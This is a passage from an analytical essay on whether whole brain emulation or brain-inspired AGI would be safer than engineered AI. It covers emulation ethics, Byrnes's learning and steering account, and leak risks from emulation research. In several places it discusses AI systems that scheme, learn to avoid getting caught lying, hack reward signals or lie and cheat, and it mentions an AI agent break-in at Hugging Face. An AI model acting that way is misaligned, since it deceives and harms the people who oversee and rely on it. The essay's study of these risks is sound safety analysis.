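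Eckersley and Sandberg think open technology would make emulation safer if emulations' computers can be kept secure. One likely reason is that many groups could then run emulations at about the same time, as Hanson expected. Outsiders could also check published software for hidden changes to an emulation's loyalties. But if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, they warn that openness may be more dangerous, since anyone who steals computing power would also have the software to run emulated people on it. They found some arguments that good security is possible, and tentatively favoured open research and free software, which would apply to today's projects too.

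The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes the premise look weaker. It shows that an attack no longer needs human hackers to carry it out, so the number of attackers can grow with the amount of computing power, as it could with emulations. But one break-in doesn't show that attackers always win, and a company can use similar agents to find and repair its own weaknesses first. If emulation arrives after other AGI, AI systems will probably have settled whether attackers or defenders have the advantage before the first emulated person needs protecting. Until that is settled, the case for openness depends on a guess about the outcome.

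### What would people owe to emulations?

The emulations themselves might also suffer. Emulated animals would probably be the first at risk, since researchers would try their methods on flies and mice before people. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them. Under such a principle, a researcher who would anaesthetise a living mouse before surgery should also simulate an anaesthetic before simulating surgery on an emulated mouse.

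The principle is useful because waiting for proof of consciousness could allow a great deal of suffering. Suppose a team runs an emulated mouse through a painful test a million times, and there is a 1% chance that it can feel pain. On average, that is as bad as hurting 10,000 real mice, though the team has actually done the equivalent of hurting either a million or none. Today's fly models are too simplified for this to be a pressing worry, but the uncertainty will grow as models improve, and laboratories will be able to run more tests.

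Bradley and Saad illustrate the problem for human emulations with an imaginary woman called Emma. In 2080, after a long pause in other AI research, a company named OpenMind builds her from the scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind is barely coherent at first, but after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error she can think clearly, and the company begins safety tests. It makes her believe she has escaped, then watches whether she copies herself or attacks her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It restores her to the moment after a nap because she works best then.

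One stage of this puts Emma through about 10 million years of experience in just under two calendar years. More than 5 million people living at normal speed would have the same amount of experience in that time, as would 5,000 people running at 1,000 times normal speed. After another 10 billion subjective years of tests on groups of copies, OpenMind sells her to the public, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

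Bradley and Saad count ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs her. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives and brainwashes her, and watches her constantly. It also confines her, holds back her abilities, makes her work without pay, and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They add that an emulation might suffer in ways no human can imagine, so a company that avoided all ten wrongs still couldn't be sure it had treated its emulation well.

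OpenMind might answer that it could give Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since most shoppers choose cheaper meat over meat from animals that lived well. Even if companies did pay, a benefit doesn't usually cancel a wrong, and pleasure for a later Emma can't compensate an earlier Emma whom the company deleted.

They don't claim that Emma's story is typical, and parts of it depend on how OpenMind made her. A faithful copy of one adult would skip the millions of years of confusion, and the donor could agree to the tests beforehand. When Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that cutting corners on people's minds would involve torture and murder, Hanson replied that experimenting on a willing emulation, or on oneself, wasn't obviously wrong. Consent helps justify the first test, but it is less convincing after the thousandth if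 the company has deleted every copy that changed its mind and kept the one that still agrees.

Many of the wrongs on the list are also safety measures, including Shulman's proposal to delete copies before their values can drift. A team that used them would give its emulations good reason to resent it. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay building such minds until they have resolved the ethical problems. A project that delayed could easily lose a race to a competitor that went ahead.

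## Is AGI built on brain principles harder to make safe?

A company building brain-inspired AGI could overtake a careful emulation project, since it wouldn't have to choose a donor or preserve the donor's likeness. But its product might also be the most dangerous of the three kinds of AGI, according to a ranking that Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* and others repeated.

### The bottom of the J

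Eth sets out Bostrom's reasoning and agrees with it. AGI based loosely on the brain would be messier than AGI designed from the ground up, so its builders would find it harder to give it the goals they wanted. An emulation might be messier still, but unlike AGI based loosely on the brain, it would come with compassion and other human values, at least if the person copied had them.

For example, engineers who designed a delivery robot by hand might write its goal in one place, where they could read and change it. If they instead copied brain circuits that evolution had built up piecemeal, the robot's preferences might be tangled up with its perception and memory.

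Eth graphs expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Safety falls at first as the design gets messier, then rises steeply near the end, where the AGI is similar enough to a brain to have human values. The curve is J-shaped, with brain-inspired AGI at the bottom. Eth based it on these arguments, without measurements.

Some invented numbers show what the shape depends on. Suppose an AGI turns out safe if its builders succeed in giving it good goals, which has a chance *d*, or if it has decent human motives anyway, which has a chance *h*. If these are independent, the chance of a safe AGI is

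1 − (1 − d)(1 − h)

Suppose *d* is 60% and *h* is 0% for engineered AI, 30% and 10% for brain-inspired AGI, and 20% and 80% for emulation. The table also shows what happens if engineered AI is as messy as brain-inspired AGI, which lowers its *d* to 30%, and if nobody works on safety, which makes *d* zero for all three.

| Invented case | Engineered AI | Brain-inspired AGI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
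| Careful builders, clean engineered design | 60% | 37% | 84% |
| Careful builders, messy engineered design | 30% | 37% | 84% |
| Builders who ignore safety | 0% | 10% | 80% |

The top row follows Eth's pattern. In the bottom row, messiness doesn't matter, because a tangled design only hinders people who are trying to change the AI's goals. The ranking for a project without safety measures therefore depends entirely on the AI's motives. Brain-inspired AGI is worse than engineered AI only if engineered AI somehow gets decent motives.

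Eth himself gives some reasons to doubt that the gap is wide. He expects the brain's messy architecture to slow attempts to make an emulation smarter, and it would presumably also slow attempts to improve a system that kept much of that architecture. He also warns that with enough computing power, people might build an engineered AI by brute force without understanding it well. Or they might breed one with genetic algorithms, which randomly change programs and keep the best performers, and its values could drift far from those its makers started with. He calls his conclusions uncertain, partly because real projects won't fit neatly into three types.

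### Engineered AI is messy too

Eth describes engineered AI as the work of programmers who think up algorithms that produce intelligence. This description fits today's language models poorly, because their behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular ideas, but they can't trace everything that leads to an answer.

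*New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, the 2026 revision of a series by the researcher Steven Byrnes, criticises the hope that reading a system's internal workings could alone make it safe. It lists scale, continual learning and competitive pressure as unsolved obstacles. Byrnes compares reading the thoughts of a brain-like AGI to judging how Magnus Carlsen is doing at chess from a list of the connections in his brain. But scale is an obstacle for language models as well. This makes the second row of the table more realistic than the first, and the claim that brain-inspired AGI would be unusually messy is now much weaker.

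Hardware could add to the difficulty. Rager and Webster discuss brain-like chips made of tiny wires that assemble themselves, so every chip has a different layout. They worry that nobody is working on how to interpret AI at that level, and note that a 97-page review of the field had only one paragraph on misaligned AI. But brain-inspired AGI could be built without such chips, and engineered AI could also use them.

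### Learning and steering

Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, gives a much more detailed account of what AGI builders might borrow from the brain. He divides the brain into two systems.

The learning system makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. Byrnes thinks its connections start out more or less random, so in a newborn animal it produces nothing more useful than twitches. With experience it builds a model of the world and learns to plan.

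The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. Among other things, it sends rewards to the learning system. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a person's might reward high social status. Their learning systems work in similar ways but learn to do very different things, just as one machine learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on what its programmers reward.

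The steering system can't use ideas the learning system has picked up. For example, a dark shape growing larger overhead often means a bird is about to catch a mouse. Evolution couldn't connect the mouse's escape reflex to its visual cortex, because no gene specifies which cortical neurons will come to represent such shapes. So mice have a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem that detects the shape and makes them run, but a system that simple can't detect debt or unfairness.

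On this account, the brain is tidier than Bostrom's argument suggests. If Byrnes is right, the source of an animal's goals is fairly separate from its knowledge, and an AGI built on the same plan would have a reward function, a piece of code that scores what happens. People would write that code and could read it, but they still wouldn't know what goals the system would learn from it.

The evidence for the division between learning and steering systems is suggestive. The part of the brain that mostly overlaps with the cortex and closely associated structures makes up 87% of a human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 22% of a frog's, which fits the idea that flexible behaviour needs a large learning system. Researchers who catalogued the cells of whole brains found the greatest variety of neurons in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have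 far more neurons. That fits a steering system full of special-purpose circuits. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, whose author had already proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training goals, calls Byrnes's synthesis remarkable. But nobody has built an AGI this way, and Byrnes concedes that assigning a given circuit to one system or the other is partly arbitrary.

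### A learner without social instincts

Suppose a company works out how the learning system learns and wants to turn it into a product. The company will also need some kind of steering system, or the program will have no reason to do anything. Byrnes thinks the program would need a drive like curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to human speech and activity. He expects these to be fairly easy to build.

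Byrnes argues that a company could build AGI without giving it compassion, guilt or a sense of fairness. His main evidence is people who lack them. A high-functioning sociopath can understand science, make elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly without being moved by the answers. A program that could do everything such a person can do would count as an AGI. In his view, the human motives that Bostrom hoped to get from emulation come from specific innate circuits in the steering system, so the company could copy the brain's intelligence without those circuits and notice no loss of performance.

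The company would then have to replace what is missing with rewards of its own. If it wants money, it might reward the program for increasing the company's bank balance. Byrnes expects this to work well until the program becomes capable enough to borrow heavily or hack the bank. Adding a penalty for lying may not help, because the company can only apply it when it notices a lie, so the program might learn not to get caught.

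The program could also understand people very well without caring about them. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes imagines watching a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody objects. Most people also feel some urge to fit in, or some sympathy if Ahmed looks sad. Byrnes argues that they mistake these feelings for a natural result of understanding others.

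The neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins also divides the brain in two, but he came to the opposite conclusion about the danger, arguing that a cortex by itself has no goals. Byrnes replied that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. One of Byrnes's readers answered that perhaps somebody should, and that text prompts could direct it. This would be attractive if it worked, but on Byrnes's account a learner without drives wouldn't learn enough to be useful. A learner that had already finished its training might be a better candidate.

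Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Evolution could shape people's goals only indirectly, by selecting innate drives that influenced what each person learned to want, but programmers can write an AGI's drives themselves. He guesses that the innate basis of human compassion and respect for norms amounts to dozens to hundreds of lines of code, so someone might discover it and put something similar in an AGI. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sketches a hypothesis about how these instincts work in the brain. One difficulty is explaining how an innate circuit could react to a friend's distress when the ideas of "friend" and "distress" are stored in a learning system that starts out random. The hypothesis is still a long way from a tested design for an AGI's rewards.

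### Language models start by imitating people

Bostrom's ranking left out a way for engineered AI to acquire human habits. A language model learns to predict what people wrote and then produces the words it predicts. If people mostly write sincere apologies, a model that copies them will mostly produce apologies that go with sincere behaviour. Byrnes says nothing similar happens in a brain, where predicting someone's words doesn't lead a person to say them unless they want to imitate the speaker. He therefore thought in 2025 that the language models of the day were generally not scheming, but expected a brain-like AGI to scheme unless somebody found a way to prevent it.

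If imitation gives engineered AI a 30% chance of having decent motives in the invented example, its chance of being safe rises from 30% to 51% with careful builders and from 0% to 30% with careless ones. Brain-inspired AGI, at 37% and 10%, is then back in last place. The ranking still holds in this version, but because of imitation rather than messiness.

The advantage may not last, because companies also train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. If people rate the answers, the training favours kindness, but it equally rewards a model that would stop being kind once betrayal benefited it. If a computer checks whether an answer is correct, the training can favour anything that passes the check. Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than older ones, which is weak evidence but fits his prediction. The agents that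 broke into Hugging Face were engineered AI.

Byrnes says about 99% of a language model's ability comes from imitation, and illustrates this with partly invented odds of solving a hard mathematical problem. The odds are 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after the model has learned from text, 1% after training on human preferences, and 30% after training on problems with checkable answers. Learning from text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in improvement, or 95%. But the later training raises the number of such problems the model solves from 1 in 1,000 to 300 in 1,000. So even if imitation supplies nearly all the ability, the later training can determine whether the model is dangerous.

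In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes extends the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He knows of only two ways for a machine to do impressive things reliably, which are to imitate people who do them or to search for actions that achieve a goal. He thinks imitation can't take a machine far beyond what people already know, so any superintelligence will have to search for such actions, which will make it ruthless unless someone prevents that. For example, a program with the goal of making a person happy might drug that person.

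Readers objected that a language model could learn to pursue results while keeping the human habits it started with. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about millions of models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make discoveries as human civilisation has, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to judge ideas by results, and that doing so would gradually erase whatever they had learned from people. One reader replied that human inventors also judge ideas by results, and most of them aren't ruthless.

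That reply seems right. Pursuing results doesn't make an agent callous if it also cares about other things, and Byrnes himself argues that a superintelligence could have a mixture of motives. But the reply doesn't show that imitated decency would survive thousands of years of further learning, and nobody has run a test remotely like the box. A brain-like AGI would face a similar problem sooner, because Byrnes expects it to keep changing as it works. A company that found the AGI's goals acceptable couldn't assume that they were the same months later.

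### Could it run on a gaming computer?

Byrnes also expects brain-like AGI to be much harder to contain because it would need so little hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AGI at human speed and even train it from scratch. He says he won't defend the number there, but he bases it on his views about what the brain computes. He thinks people show that some simple learning method can do far more than language models do, and Flourish is betting on a similar idea.

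Simulating a human brain would fill thousands of large AI chips even with simple model neurons, which is far more hardware than Byrnes guesses AGI would need. If a gaming card performs 10¹⁴ calculations a second and has 32 gigabytes of memory, Byrnes's AGI would have to do the same job as the simulation with 300 to 3,000 times less computing power and 40,000 to 80,000 times less memory.

This may be possible, since a pocket calculator adds without copying the neurons of someone doing sums. But the memory figure seems low for a system that has to learn new professions and remember years of work. Even if Byrnes is wrong by a large factor, the effect on policy would be small, because many universities and small companies could still afford an AGI that needed 1,000 gaming cards.

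He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such a system once the method is known. Governments that watch large data centres would miss most of them. He also thinks that getting from a method that looks promising to one far beyond people might take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. A team of 15 could do that much work in two years. There might be no period in which people could learn from small accidents caused by weaker versions, and Goertzel's plan of studying artificial toddlers depends on having one.

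A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* complained that Byrnes supports his controversial claims only with intuition. Another, who had modelled parts of the brain below the cortex, expected AGI to be a language model with some extra parts, which would make the contrast between brain-like AGI and language models less stark. Such a hybrid might have some human habits learned from its training text and some of the brain's efficiency. It might also combine knowledge from that text with a reward system that made it ruthless.

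### Can neuroscience supply safety measures?

Mineault and colleagues think that the brain could help make AI safe and that researchers have neglected this possibility. They sort the possible benefits into three kinds, using a framework DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness means coping with unexpected inputs, specification means getting a system to do what people intended, and assurance means being able to check that it does. Their programme has eight proposals, including training AI on recordings of brain activity, recreating the order in which evolution added abilities, and using neuroscientists' methods to examine artificial networks.

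Brain-inspired approaches to safety have the most results on robustness. An attacker can make an image classifier mistake one object for another with changes that a person would barely notice. Mineault and colleagues cite ten papers that looked to the brain for ways to resist such attacks. A self-driving car is safer if it can't be tricked into misreading a stop sign. But the same improvement would also help an AI with bad goals perceive the world more accurately, because robust perception doesn't ensure that a system cares about people's safety.

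Neuroscience has also contributed methods for looking inside artificial networks. These methods could help with any messy system, whether or not its design came from the brain. They don't require anyone to build brain-inspired AGI, so they look like one of the safer uses of neuroscience.

The proposal closest to Byrnes's concern is to work out the brain's loss and reward functions, the quantities that its learning reduces or increases. Researchers might infer them from behaviour, from artificial networks trained on similar tasks, or by comparing related species. If they found what makes people cooperate, engineers could try to build it into an AI, but they would have to leave out the desire for status and revenge, which researchers would also find. Success at resisting altered images doesn't show that engineers can transfer compassion. Mineault and colleagues admit that many of the proposals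 are still at an early stage and have appeared mainly in white papers, blog posts and short presentations.

Some brain research could make AI safer without making it much more capable, and Byrnes's model suggests which research that might be. An efficient learning rule from the cortex would be useful to anyone building an AI, and a company could make money from it immediately. An explanation of guilt would mainly help people who already wanted their AI to have a sense of guilt. Unless funders deliberately support research on the social instincts, companies are likely to learn how to copy the brain's intelligence before they learn how to copy those instincts.

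## Would brain emulation research produce brain-inspired AGI first?

Anyone who thinks an emulated person would be safer than other AGI has a reason to speed up emulation research. Foresight Institute's announcement of its *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) describes the hope that faster research could produce software copied from human brains before more dangerous AI appears. But people who want to build brain-inspired AGI also study the brain, and they can stop studying it much earlier than emulation researchers can.

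### Shared inputs

According to Eth, brain emulation and brain-inspired AGI depend on largely the same technologies. Both need fast computers to run models of the brain, though emulation needs more computing power because it has to reproduce so much detail. Both also need neuroscience, which advances with better imaging and with computational models of neurons and circuits. A programme that collected everything needed for emulation would therefore also have most of the inputs for brain-inspired AGI, the main exception being conceptual understanding.

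In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Whole Brain Emulation 2* (2014), Sandberg and Bostrom presented this overlap as a benefit, listing AI among the useful applications of partial results.

Byrnes's *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020) explains why the second route might need so much less. His best example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic movements in a crustacean's stomach. Researchers have its wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but they still can't fully explain how it works. Yet all it does is produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in a single line of code. Somebody building a robot can therefore ignore the peculiar mechanism that somebody emulating a lobster would have to get right.

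Byrnes expects the cortex to be similar. Its job is to learn from experience, predict what will happen and choose what to do, so an engineer can tell whether a substitute works. He is less confident about the instincts in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which may have no simple purpose. But the stomach rhythm is an unusually easy case. Nobody can describe in one line what a person does when she has a new idea. Byrnes also calls his optimism about understanding the cortex a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

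A team that did finish an emulation might not keep it for long. The forum post *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation* suggests that human emulation won't be a recognisable stage of development, because something more effective would become available almost as soon as emulations existed. Once the builders had changed the emulation enough, it would be brain-inspired AGI.

### The 2011 workshop

Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote a report on a two-day workshop that the Singularity Institute held after its 2011 summit. One question was whether humanity should accelerate technology related to emulation. The group's best guess was that it should not, and the deciding reason was that acceleration would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The group also thought brain-inspired AGI was likely to come before emulation, and put the chance of a good outcome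 at roughly 14% if engineered AI came first. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledged that their method of collecting expert opinion had many shortcomings.

An estimate of an 85% chance that brain-inspired AGI would arrive first is also attributed to the workshop. The estimate means little without its conditions, since it could differ a lot depending on whether it assumed a large push for emulation, and would change if it left out the possibility of engineered AI arriving before both. It is also easy to confuse with the 86% chance of a bad outcome from engineered AI, which follows from the group's 14% figure. At best, the 85% is the guess of a small group that already worried about AI, so it is more useful as an example than as evidence.

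One reader of the report doubted that partial emulation would help AI much. He accepted that researchers would have good model neurons long before they had a whole brain, but thought they would still be about as far from AGI as an engineer who has only transistors. Another reader replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, and that the brain shows how to put them together.

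Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Bostrom worked, apparently leaned weakly towards emulation coming first. One of them said that the more neurobiology people knew, the harder they generally thought it would be to get brain-inspired AGI from a partial emulation. This is only a modest reason to doubt the workshop's view, because people who know how complicated a neuron is may overestimate how much of that complexity an engineer needs.

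### How likely would success have to be?

In the earlier invented example, going straight to engineered AI carried a 30% risk of catastrophe, and going through emulation carried 23.5% in total. Suppose brain-inspired AGI carries 40% if it comes first, because it might have the brain's abilities without its compassion. Suppose also that a push for emulation would beat engineered AI, but would produce a true emulation only with probability *q* and brain-inspired AGI otherwise. The risk is then

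q × 23.5% + (1 − q) × 40%

If *q* is 15%, the total is about 37.5%, clearly worse than leaving things alone. The push breaks even when

q = (40 − 30) / (40 − 23.5) = 61%

so it pays only if it succeeds more than about 61% of the time. The table shows how much this depends on the risk from brain-inspired AGI.

| Risk if brain-inspired AGI comes first | Success rate at which the push breaks even | Total risk at 15% success |
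|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 29.0% |
| 35% | 43% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 61% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 46.0% |

If brain-inspired AGI is no more dangerous than engineered AI, brain emulation is worth pursuing even if it is unlikely to succeed, leaving aside the time lost for safety work. The case against pursuing it therefore depends heavily on Bostrom's view that brain-inspired AGI is more dangerous than engineered AI, which is less certain now because today's engineered systems are messy.

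The calculation also exaggerates how much a push could change. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI* gives 2064 as Sandberg's median prediction for the first emulation technology, and says researchers tend to expect some other AGI first. Suppose engineered AI arrives first nine times out of ten, whatever emulation researchers do. At 15% success, the push then raises the total risk from 30% to only 30.75%. The break-even point stays at 61%, because the push doesn't affect the risk in those nine cases.

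A push for emulation would need to succeed less often if brain-inspired AGI might have come first anyway. If Flourish, the company looking for the brain's core algorithm, had an even chance of beating engineered AI, the risk without a push would be 35%, and the push would need to succeed only about 30% of the time. If brain-inspired AGI were otherwise certain to come first, any chance of getting an emulation instead would be an improvement.

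### The argument from partial emulations

The 2026 post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in effect argues that *q* is very low. It begins by arguing that researchers won't go from no data to a working brain in one jump, because science doesn't usually progress that way. They will make partial brain emulations first, and even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count as one.

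The slow progress with worms and flies supports this first step, but it doesn't show that the partial results will be dangerous. Blue Brain produced many neuron models, with no sign that they brought anyone closer to AGI. Benson-Tilsen thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, but that a project close to emulating a whole human mind would already have something powerful. That is plausible, because a finished emulation would have to include whatever makes people capable, and the project probably wouldn't add all of it at the very end.

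He then argues that some parts of the brain will be much harder to copy than others. For example, instruments can reach some areas more easily. Timescales also differ, since electrical signals last milliseconds while changes in a cell's gene activity can alter its behaviour over hours. A well-funded project would probably solve the easier parts and get stuck on the rest.

How bad this is depends on which parts of the brain are understood last. Benson-Tilsen considers a model that copies only the brain's electrical activity, which might match a person for up to 30 seconds. It couldn't learn or form new concepts, and he guesses it would be about as useful as a present-day language model. So the slow process by which neurons change as they learn may be the most dangerous thing to copy, and it is also one of the hardest to observe. If it is among the last to be understood, the dangerous period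 before a complete emulation could be short.

Some invented numbers show why the length of that period matters. Suppose a project has a dangerous partial result and a 5% chance each year of leaking it, and any leak lets somebody else build brain-inspired AGI first. If the project needs five more years to finish, it has a 77% chance of avoiding a leak. If it needs 20 years, the chance falls to 36%. With the risks used earlier, even a project that is certain to finish eventually has to do so within about ten years to break even.

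Zanichelli and colleagues think it will probably never be possible to record individual cells across a whole human brain, so they would rely on rules learned from small animals. Benson-Tilsen worries that a project will fill the remaining gaps with machine learning, training the model until it performs well. This training favours whatever works, whether or not a human brain works that way, so the result would be more capable but less human than the partial emulation it started from. It might behave like a person for half a minute, then become stranger as its artificial learning rules took over.

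The most convincing part of the argument is that a virtual person could pass a conversation test with the wrong internal settings, much as the virtual worm from Hiroshima might have passed its poke test. The danger is smaller if researchers fit each part to measurements of real neurons and never reward the whole model for being useful. In one experiment on mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. But synaptic strength is only one property an emulation would need, and a team under pressure to show results might not wait for measurements of the others.

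The last risk is that the research leaks to AI developers. Benson-Tilsen thinks they are better than brain researchers at finding uses for ideas about intelligence, because that is their job. He considers it implausible that a project could keep its results secret for the many years the work would take. The researchers are also not used to secrecy, and according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, they work in separate academic laboratories. Even if the results stayed secret, the methods could leak. A team that can copy a whole brain could have copied a piece of cortex earlier, and employees take that knowledge with them when they leave.

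### Objections from readers

One reader of Benson-Tilsen's post thought leaks hardly mattered, because AI companies were already improving their systems quickly without help from neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen replied that the plan to build an emulation first assumes human minds can do something important that AI can't yet do. If so, an emulation project must eventually put that ability into a computer, where others could take it. If AI already has the ability, the emulation loses much of its strategic value.

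That is a good answer to people who want an emulated genius to outthink AI, but a weaker one to people who want emulations because they would be trustworthy. An emulation with ordinary abilities could still be useful for its motives, and a partial copy of it would give AI developers less that was new.

The same reader wanted to emulate a fly first, then a mouse, then a small primate, testing each emulation before moving on. An emulated mouse would presumably be harmless, but Benson-Tilsen was more worried about what somebody else could do with it, such as enlarging its cortex and training it on human tasks. Nobody knows whether that would work. The concern is reasonable because humans and mice have broadly similar cortical circuits, but a larger cortex might only make the emulation better at things mice already do.

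*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a different reason to expect little spillover, arguing that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If a complete emulation is uncompetitive, a company has little reason to run an incomplete one. The company might still want to extract a learning method and rebuild it efficiently, as Byrnes's programmer did with the rhythm.

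Benson-Tilsen says he is far from an expert in neuroscience, and gives several ways he could be wrong. AI developers might find partial emulations harder to use than he expects. A copy of only the brain's electrical activity might be both easy to make and useful. Mapping connections might do more good than harm if nobody tries to work out the brain's learning algorithm. Flourish, or a similarly funded group called Astera Neuro, might also have already discovered the dangerous algorithms without turning them into a finished AI. An emulation project would then have little left to leak and could reasonably try to win the race, which is the case in the calculation where any chance of success is an improvement.

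### Can people copy a brain without understanding it?

At a workshop in March 2019, Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes whole brain emulation, raised the possibility that emulation research would reveal the insight that made superintelligent AI possible. According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research need not do so, because an emulator can copy what neurons do at a low level without learning what algorithm they carry out together.

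A reader of Benson-Tilsen's post pointed out that full access to the inner workings of language models hasn't produced a theory of how they think. A perfect copy of a brain might be just as hard to explain.

Making the copy is the difficult part. Byrnes, in a reply to Benson-Tilsen, compares it to simulating the 1972 video game Pong. He says that the fastest modern computer can't run the game in real time if it has to simulate every transistor in the original machine, though anyone who understands the game can program it easily. An emulation team would face the same problem if it tried to simulate every molecule in a brain. To decide which details to leave out, it would need some understanding of what the circuits are for, as Sandberg and Bostrom accept in their own roadmap.

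AI developers might not need an explanation either. They already train networks they don't understand, and could treat a copied piece of cortex as another component. If Koene and Sandberg are right, an emulation project is less likely to leak a theory of intelligence, but their argument gives little reassurance that it wouldn't leak a working part.

### Byrnes's case for brain maps

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim at a human emulation, but he defends brain mapping, one of the main things such projects need. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that brain mapping would do more for safety than for AI's abilities.

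His reason is that an adult cortex has already learned most of what it knows, so a map of it would mainly record the result of that learning. Similarly, the final connection strengths in a face recogniser reveal little about how the engineer trained it. Researchers have also published an enormous number of papers on the cortex, so he doubts that one more map would do more than slightly help an AI developer find its learning algorithm.

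In his exchange with Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes describes the brain's steering system, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, as a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with a particular job, such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten more groups each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could show which groups were worth studying first, but it couldn't replace the studies themselves. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also want to map these deep areas, and note that the existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave out the structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

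Byrnes wants researchers to understand how compassion works before they understand how the cortex learns. But he says nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms currently study the learning system, and few of them study how the brain calculates its rewards.

Benson-Tilsen thinks Byrnes may be right about maps, but believes it only "a little bit". A whole-brain map includes the cortex, and publishing it would probably make a partial emulation easier. He also distrusts promises that a project will speed up AI a little and safety a lot. People have made such promises before with bad results, and funders couldn't tell in advance which projects would do harm. Byrnes replied that this history justifies suspicion but doesn't refute a particular argument. He thinks the weight given to the harm of speeding up AGI should be "high but not infinite".

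This stems from a disagreement about how long people can delay AGI. Benson-Tilsen thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it considerably, and doubts that research on rewards alone would make it safe. Byrnes thinks a lasting worldwide ban on basic AI research is extremely unlikely, and so believes slow safety projects such as brain mapping should start now. Someone who expects a long delay has more reason to worry about research that could shorten it.

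Byrnes has the better argument about maps because he asks what each result could be used for, while the term "partial emulation" covers both a neuron model and a nearly complete mind. But his plan is slow, and engineered AGI could easily come first. In 2023 he hoped for whole human connectomes in the 2030s, which a researcher who had worked on the fly connectome told him was too optimistic. By 2026 he was talking about a bare-bones human map in 2040, or in 2050 or later. A mouse map would be ready sooner, but he thinks human social instincts may differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's. Connection maps also miss many of the chemical signals that matter in the hypothalamus.

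A complete map of a human brain wouldn't put emulation in the lead either, though *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* says it might produce a near tie. Builders of brain-inspired AGI could replace circuits they didn't understand with their own software. An emulation team would have to learn what those circuits did in a particular person and transfer her memories without damaging them. That could take years, so it would still need secrecy and luck to finish first.

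### Would better probes favour emulation?

Eth hopes to avoid the problem by choosing technologies that help emulation more than they help brain-inspired AGI. He proposes nanoscale neural probes, which are small enough to record inside synapses in a living brain. He argues that much of the brain's information processing happens at this scale, so emulation is unlikely without such probes. Brain-inspired AGI doesn't have to reproduce that processing exactly, so it can do without them. Developing probes should therefore help emulation catch up.

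The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If emulation requires probes, then having them raises its chance of coming first above zero, but perhaps only slightly, since a team would still need to scan the brain, build the model and run it. Brain-inspired AGI might lack only an understanding of what the brain's circuits do, and Eth says probes could reveal the structure and function of circuits in living brains.

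With the invented risks, each percentage point of probability that moves from engineered AI to emulation lowers the total risk by 0.065 points, and each one that moves to brain-inspired AGI raises it by 0.1. To keep the total risk from rising, probes would have to add about one and a half points to emulation's chance of coming first for every point they added to brain-inspired AGI's. If they raised emulation's chance from zero to 2% and brain-inspired AGI's from 20% to 25%, the total risk would go up by 0.37 points. Eth would have a much better case if only the recordings were missing and the other parts of emulation were nearly ready, but those parts aren't nearly ready today.

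### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

Artificial neural networks began in the 1940s with a simple mathematical model of a neuron. Later, designers of image recognisers borrowed from experiments on the visual cortex of cats, in which individual cells responded to edges in small parts of the scene. Both ideas were important, but they came from small experiments and simplified models, not from complete wiring maps or detailed simulations.

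Benson-Tilsen also has the impression that few ideas have passed from brains to AI. He thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't yet discovered much that AI could use. A sceptic could instead say that engineers have little use for the brain's methods and will continue to ignore them. The record so far fits both explanations. For now, AI contributes more to brain mapping than brain mapping does to AI.

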